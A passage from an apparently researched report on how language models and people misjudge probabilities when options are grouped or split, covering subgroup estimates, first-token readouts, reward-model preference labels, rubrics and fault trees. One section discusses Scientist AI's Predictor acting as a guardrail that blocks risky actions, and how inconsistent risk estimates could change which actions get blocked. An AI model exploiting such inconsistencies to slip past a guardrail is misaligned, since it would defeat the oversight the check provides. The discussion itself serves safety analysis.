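Averaging won't help if the estimates share the same errors, as when a model exaggerates the differences between groups in the same way each time. Subgroup estimates may also be least reliable when people's opinions diverge widely, which is when they seem most needed. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that asking a model to answer as a particular kind of person works less well in those cases.

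### Which estimate to prefer

Wolf and colleagues' results favour the detailed estimate, but Potash's are mixed. The table shows each estimate's average error in log-odds over 130 comparisons per model (some items allowed two). The last column covers only comparisons with a gap above 0.5.

| Model | Error of direct answer | Error of rebuilt estimate | Rebuilt estimate closer when the gap was large |
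|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.33 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 1 of 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.37 | 0.44 | 6 of 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 10 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.73 | 0.66 | 16 of 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 13 of 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 9 of 32 |

The rebuilt estimate was better on average for Gemini and worse for Haiku and DeepSeek. Gemini's 16 out of 25 could easily be chance on its own, but the contrast with Haiku's 9 out of 32 is harder to explain that way.

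Splitting a question into parts helps when a model estimates the parts correctly but combines them wrongly. In one of Potash's additional items, about cause and effect, 54% of 300 batteries came from an older production line. DeepSeek had to estimate what share of the 300 would have kept more than 80% of their capacity if all of them had been charged slowly. It gave the correct share of batteries from each line and the correct success rate for slow charging on each, which combine to 0.605. But its direct answer was 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. Since 71% of those came from the older line, the direct answer in effect gave that line a weight of 71% instead of 54%.

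On the main items, by contrast, when DeepSeek's two estimates were far apart, its largest errors were in the probabilities of the circumstances, which are the weights. An error in a weight matters more when the conditional probabilities differ more between circumstances. In the plant example, raising the probability that the Gazette is careful by 0.10 lowers the rebuilt estimate by only 0.10 × (0.374 − 0.114) = 0.026. If the two conditional probabilities were 0.05 and 0.95, the same error would shift the estimate by 0.09.

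This may be one reason to trust subgroup estimates more for populations. The sizes of age or education groups can come from a census, but the models in Potash's test had to infer the weights from evidence. A detailed estimate seems most worthwhile when the weights are known and the model has judged the parts well on similar questions. Otherwise, a large gap between the detailed and direct estimates is a reason to investigate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) argues for resolving such conflicts by using the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast, since the numbers alone don't show which forecast is wrong.

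### Why Scientist AI needs the estimates to agree

Some proposals for safer AI depend on this kind of consistency. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes one such proposal, Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with the initial training of language models, which teaches them to predict the next words in a text.

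The Predictor can answer a question directly, or a second component, the Explainer, can first propose statements that bear on it. The Predictor then judges how likely those statements are and averages its answers over them, as in the law of total probability. Bengio and colleagues think the direct answers may be incoherent and expect the averaging to improve them.

Agreement between the two methods matters for safety because the Predictor also acts as a guardrail, blocking an action if its estimated risk of harm is above a limit. If the direct estimate is below the limit and the one built from parts is above it, whether the action is blocked depends on which estimate is used. The same problem could affect any risk estimate built from several steps.

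The training objective is also supposed to penalise inconsistent probabilities, so that a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion increases the training loss. But the proposal sets out requirements for such a system and reports no results from a trained one. Given the gaps in Potash's models, a developer who built a similar system from an ordinary language model could not assume that the two estimates would agree. Those gaps don't show that Scientist AI would fail, because Potash's models were not trained with such an objective.

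## Do models show the human bias or a different one?

Some models make errors that look human on average, but none of the theories of human judgment explains all of their errors. Jev's errors are the most like people's. The d3 models and Qwen3.8-27B make errors that most of the theories rule out, and some of those errors come from the way researchers obtain a probability from the model.

### A pull towards one half

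Costello and Watts's noise formula, (1 − 2d)P + d, puts the average estimate closer to 1/2 than the true proportion P is. Li and colleagues did not fit this formula to their data, but doing so is easy with their published averages. Coherent answers would average 1/3 for a single label and 2/3 for a pair. With d = 0.14, the formula gives 0.38 and 0.62 instead, which the table compares with Jev's average answers.

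| Question | Formula, d = 0.14 | Jev, ChaosNLI | Jev, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.38 | 0.378 | 0.383 |
| Is the label either Y or Z? | 0.62 | 0.624 | 0.624 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.62 | 0.696 | 0.638 |

Jev's answers for single labels and pairs match the formula almost exactly on both datasets. This supports the formula, because the same value of d has to fit both. "Not X" describes the same event as "either Y or Z", so it should also average 0.62, but Jev's overall average for it is 0.674.

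A tendency to answer "yes" wouldn't explain this, because it would raise "either Y or Z" too. People tend to agree with survey statements, but *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) cites evidence that language models respond differently from people when researchers change questions in ways that affect this tendency.

The formula also fails for individual answers. With d = 0.14, average estimates can't go below 0.14 or above 0.86, but Jev's answers range from 0.01 to 0.99. They are 0.337 away from 1/2 on average, so the underlying probabilities would have to average 0.337/0.72 = 0.47 away, out of a possible 0.5. Jev would then have to be almost certain about nearly every item, including many on which the human annotators disagreed.

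If Jev were misreading stored cases at random, its answers would also vary between identical requests. With 100 cases and d = 0.14, two answers to the same question would differ by about 0.04 on average. Jev's answers differ by only 0.012, which would require about 1,100 cases. The Bayesian sampler fits less well. With β = 1, about five cases would produce the same pull towards 1/2, but would allow only six different answers, from 1/7 to 6/7. Training could still have given Jev a fixed pull towards 1/2, in which case the formula would describe the errors but not their cause.

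No value of d fits Qwen's first-token answers. A pull towards 1/2 would make them average more than 1/3 for single labels and at least 1/2 for pairs, but they average 0.238 and 0.435. Qwen's written answers for negated statements average 0.713, which is further from 1/2 than the coherent value of 0.667.

Older language models fit better. Zhu and Griffiths combined models' answers into expressions that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). If every answer is off by the same amount d, the errors cancel in expressions with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, while one extra plus term leaves an error of d and two leave 2d. All four models followed this pattern, as people do. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated their questions, the answers varied most when their average was near 1/2, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. This is weak evidence, though, because a scale from 0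 to 1 leaves little room for variation near its ends.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that next-word training causes the pattern. Under certain assumptions, a model that predicts the next word well is averaging over the processes that could have produced the text, which resembles the sampler's use of a prior. One assumption is that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which they acknowledge may not hold for individual words. The explanation should also apply to newer language models, but Qwen's errors don't fit it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt a general pull towards 1/2, citing findings that models' written confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100% and that reasoning models rarely give mid-range values.

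### Why counting options can't explain the merged options

For yes/no questions, the ignorance-prior formula is the same as the noise formula, so it fits Jev's single labels and pairs equally well, with λ = 0.72. When Jev sees all three labels in a list, the prior drops from 1/2 to 1/3, so the formula predicts that every label's probability will drop by 0.28 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 0.047. The average drop has to be 0.047 because the list answers sum to 1. But for individual labels, the yes/no and list answers differ by an average of 0.091 in absolute value, nearly twice the predicted 0.047.

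The merging experiment by Noh and colleagues is a harder test. Suppose a judge follows p = λq + (1 − λ)/n, and A and B are two of the n options. In the original list, A gets λq(A) + (1 − λ)/n. After the merger there are n − 1 options, so "A or B" gets λ(q(A) + q(B)) + (1 − λ)/(n − 1). The difference between them is:

λq(B) + (1 − λ)/(n(n − 1))

Neither term can be negative, so the merged option cannot get less than A. But the smallest d3 model gave merged options at least five points less than their most likely member in 31% of cases.

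Giving the prior more weight doesn't help explain the result. In the guitar example, the merged option got only 0.31 against a single rival, while someone who ignored the picture and only counted options would have given it 0.50. Fox and Rottenstreich's odds formula, the noise model's average predictions, and the 1994 version of support theory also give a merged option at least as much probability as each of its members.

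Noh and colleagues compared how well averages of the members' strengths and the sum of those strengths predict the strength of a merged option. An option's strength is its probability divided by the total probability of the options outside the merger.

Coherence requires the sum of the members' strengths, but in the smallest model the sum was typically wrong by a factor of about 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the geometric mean. At 8.4 billion parameters, the sum was wrong by a factor of 3.5 and the ordinary average by 2.5. The stronger member alone was more accurate than the sum but less accurate than either average. These factors are converted from the published logarithmic errors.

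With the geometric mean, one very unlikely member can greatly lower an option's probability. Suppose the model originally gave "upper left" 0.98, "bottom right" 0.0001 and "center" 0.0199 (only the 0.98 comes from the experiment). The strengths of the two merged positions are about 49 and 0.005. Their geometric mean is 0.50, which gives the merged option a probability of 0.33, close to the observed 0.31. The ordinary average of the strengths would give it 0.96.

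This may result from how d3 calculates probabilities. The model gives each option a score, and the option's probability is proportional to e^score. If the score for "A or B" is halfway between the scores for A and B, its strength is the geometric mean of the strengths of A and B. So the model may be scoring how well an option's text matches the picture, and giving a middling score to text that is half wrong. No one has tested this directly, and the geometric mean fits the larger models much less well.

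Training can also reverse the error, so it isn't a fixed property of this kind of model. In pilot runs, Noh and colleagues tried a reward that encouraged the smallest model to put all its probability on the group of options with the highest target probability. Before training, the model gave merged options without the correct answer 0.66 times their members' total probability. Afterwards, it gave them 3.7 to 5.2 times that total.

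### GPT-5's errors with "A or B"

Averaging can't explain the human version of this mistake, because an average of two probabilities can't be lower than both. People in the election study often gave "A or B" a lower probability than either of its members, while GPT-5 almost never did.

Imannezhad and colleagues argue that GPT-5's errors resemble an early quantum-probability model, which allows the judged probability of "A or B" to fall below that of A or that of B, but not below both. They also found that the correlation between how much participants underrated "A or B" and how much they overrated "A and B" was 0.97 for the participants GPT-5 simulated and 0.03 for people. They take this as a sign that one mechanism produces both of GPT-5's errors.

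Simple arithmetic could produce the same correlation. If P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B), then whenever "A and B" is three points above A, "A or B" must be three points below B, so the two error scores are identical whatever caused the errors. GPT-5's error rates also differed between the two sets of states in the study, which would raise the correlation across all simulated participants. Imannezhad and colleagues themselves warn that GPT-5 may have made too few errors for the correlation to mean much.

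### What the readout contributes

Qwen's first-token and written probabilities err in opposite directions on the same questions. A single bias in how Qwen judges the items would not cause this, so some of the difference must come from the readout.

First-token probabilities can be misleading because a model can express the same answer with different words. Suppose it gives 0.40 to "yes", 0.20 to "correct" and 0.40 to "no". The usual calculation leaves out "correct" and returns 0.40/0.80 = 0.50, although the two words for agreement have a total probability of 0.60.

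This problem was small for most of Qwen's answers. For negated statements, "yes" and "no" together had a median probability of 0.974. Counting the rest as "yes" would add less than three points, while the average answer was 17 points too low. The median for "either Y or Z" was lower, at 0.877, but counting the rest as "yes" would still only raise the average answer from 0.435 to about 0.50, far below 0.667.

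A preference for the word "no" might explain more of the shortfall. On its worst label, Qwen gave the statement a probability of 0.11 and its negation 0.42. Both answers would fit an underlying probability of about 0.29 if the readout cut the odds of "yes" to 30% of their proper value. But a fixed preference should affect all the labels, and Qwen's average error was 0.48 for this label and only about 0.11 for "contradiction".

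Answering "no" to a statement containing "not" is ambiguous in English, because it can mean "no, it isn't", which agrees with the statement. This ambiguity can't be the main cause either, since Qwen's answers were even further below the coherent average for "either Y or Z", which doesn't contain "not".

A model may favour a particular letter or position in a list of options. Merging two options can change the letters of the others, so a model that favours "A" may change its answer even if it interprets the picture the same way. For the smallest Qwen3-VL model, Noh and colleagues found that sensitivity to order could account for all but 6.9 of the 21.7 points of disagreement between regrouped and original questions.

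The gap between a model's written confidence and its token confidence also depends on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), researchers kept a model's answer fixed and changed only the context in which they read its token probability. This shifted the gap by about its own size. The tests used short factual questions in English, mostly with open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and did not cover models that reason before answering.

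*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, by Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, includes an example of why reasoning could matter. They gave Llama-3.3-70B statistics about burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers. In a multiple-choice question about one worker's probability of anxiety, the model assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct answer, which was 11%. When it continued a conversation about the worker's condition, it first chose anxiety, then calculated a probability of 14.6% for burnout and 10.5% for anxiety. A readout taken at the start of that reply would have favoured the wrong condition, although the model worked out the right numbers a few lines later.

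### Copying from human text

Language models learn from human-written text, so they may reproduce human errors. They do learn how people use words for probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that 19 models, taken together, ranked such words in the same order as people and closely matched human readings of "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But a model can learn what "unlikely" means without learning to give each day of the week a probability of 1/7.

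*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of copying. The study gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B a description of two fictional currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, the prompt included the statement that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That preference doesn't imply that people like Tenits better, because 12 is more than 11. Both models still tended to favour payments in Tenits.

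In another experiment, the models read about people's willingness to accept bets that could lose money, then decided whether to accept the same bets. They followed the reported behaviour about as closely when it came from 43 people as when it came from 10,583. Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave models the abstracts of papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. After reading that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, GPT-4o made choices that implied a weight of 1.79. When it read an abstract that reported a weight of 1.07, its choices implied 1.04.

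These experiments show that models copy behaviour described in a prompt, which is different from copying errors in their training data. The prompts with abstracts told the models to use only the information provided. Without an abstract, GPT-4o's weight on losses was only 1.09, although its training data probably included a lot of writing about loss aversion. The experiments also measured choices, and none varied a partition.

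Jev and Qwen largely agree about which labels are likely (rank correlation of 0.87 between their single-label probabilities), but the sizes of their negation errors have a correlation of only 0.18. Qwen's errors also often go in the opposite direction from people's. If copying from training data were the main cause of partition dependence, different models should make similar errors on the same items.

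Model size provides weaker evidence against copying. Larger models predict human text better, so they might be expected to copy human errors more faithfully, yet Zhu and Griffiths found smaller errors in larger models. But models can also learn probability theory from that text, and larger models may learn it better. Copying cannot be ruled out for Jev, because its developer has published little about how it trained the model.

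### How to separate the explanations

Like people, Jev assigns too much probability to possibilities judged separately, and the d3 models assign too little to broad categories. Qwen's first-token answers assign too little to possibilities judged separately. Naming the alternatives to X lowers both Jev's and Qwen's answers. In people, this seems to happen only when the named examples are atypical.

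The test that would separate the ignorance prior from noise in people could also work on models. It uses an event with a probability of 0.30 on the evidence alone. Researchers could describe the possibilities in three ways, each in a new conversation, and ask only for the event's probability, so that the model doesn't have to make a list of answers sum to 1. The table shows the predictions for d = 0.15 and λ = 0.7. In the last column, the question splits the event into two equally likely parts, A and B.

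| Explanation | The event or anything else | The event or five named rivals | "A or B" or anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards 1/2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Ignorance prior | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Averaging the parts | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Researchers would need to repeat the questions with both first-token and written readouts, and with the possibilities in different orders. If a difference appeared with only one readout, that would suggest that the readout caused it.

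Copying would be harder to isolate, because a model that copied people would probably give probabilities close to the ignorance prior. Adding a fictional report to the prompt that people do the opposite would show whether the model follows such a description. To test copying from training data, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on text containing people's probability judgments and one on the same text with those judgments made coherent.

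## Do the categories offered to annotators and model judges change preference labels?

The categories probably do change preference labels, but no published study appears to have varied only the categories and measured the effect. The closest experiments change how a model judge gives its answer. The rest of the evidence comes by analogy from research on how people choose among grouped options and weigh lists of criteria.

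A preference label records which of two responses a human annotator or a language model judged better. As *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) notes, labels from people are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to tune language models. Developers use the labels to fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

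### From labels to rewards

Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is:

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

This is support theory's formula with e^r in place of support. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85.

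The partition depends on the form the judge fills in. A form may offer only "A" and "B", or it may add a tie or split each side into "slightly better" and "much better". A safety form may have a single "unsafe" label or a separate label for each type of harm. Some developers use a rubric, a list of criteria each worth some points, and must decide how many criteria to write for each topic.

### Two worked examples

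The ignorance-prior formula gives a rough estimate of how much the form could affect preference labels. The examples below use λ = 0.8, which is close to the 0.75 that fits the decision analysts' forecasts of their society's size.

Suppose the evidence gives a response a 20% chance of being unsafe. If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", the formula predicts a judged probability of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.26. If the form splits "unsafe" into four types of harm and keeps one "safe" label, the prior for "unsafe" rises from 1/2 to 4/5, and the judged probability rises to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 4/5 = 0.32. A developer who compared the two sets of judgments might conclude that the second set of responses was more dangerous, even if the responses were identical.

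This assumes that annotators choose each label about as often as they think it is correct. Annotators who always choose the most likely label could do the opposite. Suppose a response has a 60% chance of being unsafe, divided equally among the four types of harm. With two labels, the annotator gives "unsafe" 58% and chooses it. With five labels, the annotator gives each type of harm 16% and "safe" 36%, and so chooses "safe". Even an unbiased annotator would choose "safe" from the five labels, because each type of harm has a true probability of 15% and "safe" has 40%.

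Suppose annotators compare two responses, A and B, and the true chance that they prefer A is 70%. The formula reduces this to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.66, and the fitted reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66. A still has the higher reward, because the pull towards 1/2 can't reverse a preference as long as the form has the same number of options favouring each response, with or without a tie option.

Larger gaps shrink more. A true preference of 95% becomes 86%, which cuts the gap from 2.94 to 1.82, and no preference can produce a gap above 2.20. The reward model would therefore understate how much better the best responses are. A form with two options favouring A and one favouring B could also reverse a close preference, turning a true preference of 47% for A into 51%.

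Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction for the share of responses that a model judge marks as correct. It also works for "unsafe" labels. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that the judge labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe responses that the judge labels safe. The corrected share is:

(observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

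In the safety example, the two-label form has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and the correction turns 26% back into 20%. The five-label form has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.84, and the correction turns 32% back into 20%. But a developer who measured the error rates on the two-label form and applied them to the five-label form would get 27.5%. The correction estimates only the overall share of unsafe responses. It doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so it can't repair a reward model's training data.

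### Scores, ties and forced choices

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. GPT-5 scored responses one at a time from 0 to 100, but used about 20 different scores, so 66.5% of comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties. The researchers then showed GPT-5 7,000 pairs and asked whether A was better, B was better or the two were tied. It declared a tie in only 3.9%.

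In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 had given both responses the same score, although one was better by the study's reference standard. When asked to compare them directly, GPT-5 chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. The change in format therefore changed many labels, mostly for the better. But the direct comparison also showed GPT-5 the two responses side by side, which may have helped it more than the shorter list of options did.

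Asking for a winner can also produce a preference label when the judge rates the two responses almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored pairs of responses on a 10-point scale, and the average gap between the two scores was only 0.19 points for the first model and 0.36 for the second. Both models still chose winners when they compared the responses directly. On many questions where the scores were almost equal, the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

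These results are compatible because a direct comparison helps when one response is better but adds noise when neither is. If the winner is random, a reward model trained on many labels for the same pair will learn to score the two responses almost equally. With only one label per pair, it will learn from that random label as if it were a real preference.

A tie option is supposed to prevent this, but judges choose it at very different rates. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) analyses 13,952 comparisons of arguments, in which people chose "tie" 14% of the time for logic, 16% for dialectic and 18% for rhetoric. Mistral-7B, a small language model, chose it up to 92% of the time when prompted to reason step by step. A bias towards giving each option an equal share can't explain that figure, because it would bring the share of ties closer to one third.

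People use the tie option more when the choice is hard. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzed data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, and found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models but 21.1% across closely matched pairs. It also tested three ways of counting ties: dropping them, giving each side half a vote, and counting them against whichever model comes first in a fixed order.

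How the developer treats ties can change a reward gap substantially. Suppose 50 annotators prefer A, 30 prefer B and 20 choose "tie". The fitted gap is 0.51 if the developer drops the ties, 0.41 if each tie counts as half a vote for each side, and zero if the ties count against A.

Developers also disagree about what counts as a tie. To offset order effects, researchers commonly ask a model judge to compare each pair of responses twice, once in each order. If the two judgments conflict, *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* records a tie. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) instead picks a winner at random, although its judge can also answer "no preference". So the same two judgments can become a tie in one dataset and a preference in another.

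### Longer and shorter rating scales

Some preference labels come from ratings, with the higher-rated response counting as preferred. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six language models rate the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They rescaled the ratings to a common range and measured how closely each model's own ratings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

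Average agreement across the scales was 0.95 for toxicity and 0.96 for moral choices, but 0.74 for the quality of open-ended answers. On those answers it was 0.48 for Mistral-7B. The lower agreement is more of a concern for preference labels, which often compare open-ended answers, than for safety labels. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none of them reasoned before answering, so newer judges may be more consistent.

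Twelve graduate students rated 150 of the items on all three scales. Agreement between their average ratings and the models' was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.81 on the 0–10 scale and 0.84 on the 0–100 scale. The best scale also varied with the task. The 0–10 scale was the worst overall but the best for open-ended answers.

These differences provide little evidence about partition dependence, because the judges could give fractional scores. A judge using the 0–5 scale could answer 3.7, so a shorter scale did not necessarily mean fewer categories. The experiment shows that the range of numbers can affect ratings, which is a different effect.

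*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) varied the number of possible scores from roughly ten to roughly a hundred. In one comparison, which used the judge's most probable score for each response, the finer scale reduced ties from 13% to 9% when the judge reasoned step by step, but increased them from 17% to 20% when it did not. So a finer scale doesn't always help a judge distinguish between responses.

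To isolate the effect of the partition, researchers would have to show judges the same pairs with the same instructions, change only the list of options, and fit a reward model to each set of labels.

### How people choose from grouped options

Research on human choices is older and more extensive, but it concerns money, consumer goods and job applicants rather than labels. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, argue that people who divide something among options first sort the options into groups, then lean towards giving each group an equal share. Someone who splits savings evenly among "domestic stocks", "international stocks" and "bonds" puts two thirds into stocks. If the menu lists "stocks", "domestic bonds" and "international bonds", an even split puts only one third into stocks.

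Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found this pattern when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread experiences over time and chose several items from a menu. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the six original experiments with 607 Americans, and Li and Feldman published the replication in 2024. Grouping had an effect in all three. The effect was 2.12 standard deviations in one experiment, compared with 3.54 in the original, and 0.43 in another, compared with 1.34.

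But Li did not replicate the finding that people with more relevant experience depend less on the grouping. In Fox and Clemen's experiments, knowledge did seem to reduce this dependence in probability judgments. Li's result is a reason to doubt that hiring expert annotators would remove an effect of categories on choices.

Another experiment from the 2005 paper failed to replicate. According to Ding and Feldman, people chose sweets from three bowls that held four types in total, and their choices depended on how the types were distributed among the bowls. In *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments of this kind with 300 participants and found no effect in adults, even when they followed the original methods closely. This doesn't contradict Li's results, because Li did not repeat the sweets experiment. Reichelson and colleagues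 don't dispute that partition dependence exists. When people already know which sweets they like, grouping by bowl may be too weak a cue to affect their choices.

Grouping options also affects experts making more serious choices. *Let's choose one of each* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that people selected a more diverse set of job applicants when the applicants were grouped by gender, nationality or university. In the university experiment, 121 experienced human-resources managers reviewed 16 applicants from four universities, according to HR Dive. Merely telling people that the applicants belonged to different categories did not increase diversity, so the layout seems to have mattered more than knowing the categories.

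However, an annotator usually picks one label, so they can't spread their choice over several groups. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein tested such choices in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*. In one experiment, everyone saw the same six charities and wrote down one to receive $10. When the menu listed the three animal charities separately and put the three environmental ones on a single line, 85% picked an animal charity. When the menu grouped the animal charities instead, 53% did. Across all the experiments, listing options separately increased the share of people choosing them by an average of 28 percentage points.

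When Tannenbaum and colleagues had participants pick a household chore, 82% picked an indoor one if the indoor chores had separate lines on the menu and 44% if they shared a line. This result counts against the first explanation they considered, that separate listing draws attention to an option. If it did, people should avoid unpleasant options more when the menu lists them separately.

A better explanation is that people take a separate line as a sign that an option is popular. Participants judged options listed separately to be 23 points more popular than grouped ones. When participants estimated the popularity of each group before seeing the menu, the effect of grouping on their choices fell from 41 points to 29. Beliefs about popularity therefore explain only part of the effect.

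Similarly, an annotator who sees four separate types of harm on a safety form might infer that its designers expect many harmful responses, or that other annotators often choose those labels. But the effect would probably be smaller than 28 points, because the participants mostly chose by taste, while annotators have a response in front of them and instructions for judging it.

### Splitting attributes and rubrics

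Decision analysts often ask people to weight the attributes that matter in a decision, such as cost and environmental damage, which is a closer parallel to rubrics. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports an experiment in which participants weighted three objectives that the researchers had divided into three to six attributes. Participants gave significantly more weight to objectives with more attributes. The bias was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from judgments of whole options.

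*The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) studied a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. For nearly all the local residents, an objective's total weight grew in proportion to its number of attributes, as it would if they ignored the content and weighted every attribute equally. Most of the university students in the study avoided this bias.

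That result, in which residents showed the bias individually, helps answer an objection to the older research. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that average weights across a large group tend to even out, so the averages can't show that individuals have a bias.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes one of the two main explanations, which is that people start with equal weights and adjust too little, as in the ignorance-prior account of probability. Its data from employees of an electric utility support this explanation.

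*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* instead suggests that the numbers people assign mainly reflect how they rank the attributes. Suppose someone gives cost 100 points and the environment 90, which is 47% of the total. If the analyst splits the environment into water and wildlife, the same person might keep cost at 100 and give water 90 and wildlife 80. The environment's share then rises to 63%, although the person never intended to make it more important.

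Splitting a criterion in a rubric can change the weights even if the judge is unbiased. If accuracy, clarity and safety are worth ten points each, safety makes up a third of the score. If the developer splits safety into three criteria worth ten points each, its share rises to 60%.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. It uses HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark in which a language model grades responses against criteria written by physicians. The researchers split a criterion worth P points into N criteria worth P/N points each, so the total weight stays the same. They then have the same model grade the same responses again.

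They expect splitting a criterion to change the scores in a predictable direction. Suppose a six-point criterion lists three requirements, and a response meets two of them. If the criterion demands all three, the response earns nothing before the split and four points after it. If the criterion demands any one, the response earns six points before and four after. For criteria that deduct points, splitting has the opposite effect on the score.

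These changes are not partition dependence, because splitting the criterion also changes the rule for awarding points. To test for partition dependence, the researchers could apply the original "all" or "any" rule to the separate verdicts and compare the result with the verdict on the unsplit criterion. If the two differed, the model's verdicts on the same response would be inconsistent.

Splitting criteria can still be worthwhile. *Prosa* (2026), which presents a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that a judge can answer a narrow yes/no question more reliably than it can combine many considerations into one score. It cites a method that made model judges more accurate and reward models more stable by repeatedly splitting broad criteria and removing those that overlap or conflict. Removing overlaps matters because two criteria that cover the same fault penalise a response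 twice for it.

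## How does the list of scenarios change an estimate of risk?

People tend to give a danger more total probability when a list divides it into several scenarios, and less when the list leaves some scenarios out, even if it includes a line for "other". The evidence for this is good for car trouble but much weaker for AI risk, because surveys about AI usually change other things along with the list.

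### Pruned fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that divides the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks with little or no track record, such as a leak from buried nuclear waste. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when something is missing from a tree. The figures below come from their later account, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

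College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch causes. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". One pruned version left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and another left out the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone read a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Professional mechanics did the same task with either the full tree or the first pruned one.

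| Branch (% of failures) | Students, full tree | Students, first pruned tree | Students, second pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, first pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
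| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| "All other" plus the missing branches, from the full tree | – | 46.8 | 61.1 | – | 44.1 |

If the students had allowed for the missing branches, "all other problems" would have risen from 7.8% to 46.8% on the first pruned tree. It rose to only 14.0%, which means it received 16% of the missing probability. On the second pruned tree it received 28%. The rest went to the branches still listed.

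The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved 41% of the missing probability to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, although groups of 13 and 16 mechanics are too small to measure the difference precisely. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

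A second study is more relevant to risk estimates because it also asked how likely a car is to fail to start for any reason. People who saw a pruned tree gave a lower estimate than people who saw the full one. So an incomplete list can lower the estimate of the total risk as well as shift probability between its causes.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two made people consider it more important, while adding detail within branches had only small effects. This fits Fox and Clemen's experiment on business schools, in which naming the schools changed people's judgments only when each school had its own branch.

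These experiments don't tell us which tree produces better estimates. Finding out would take records of why cars actually failed to start.

### Why "other" stays too small

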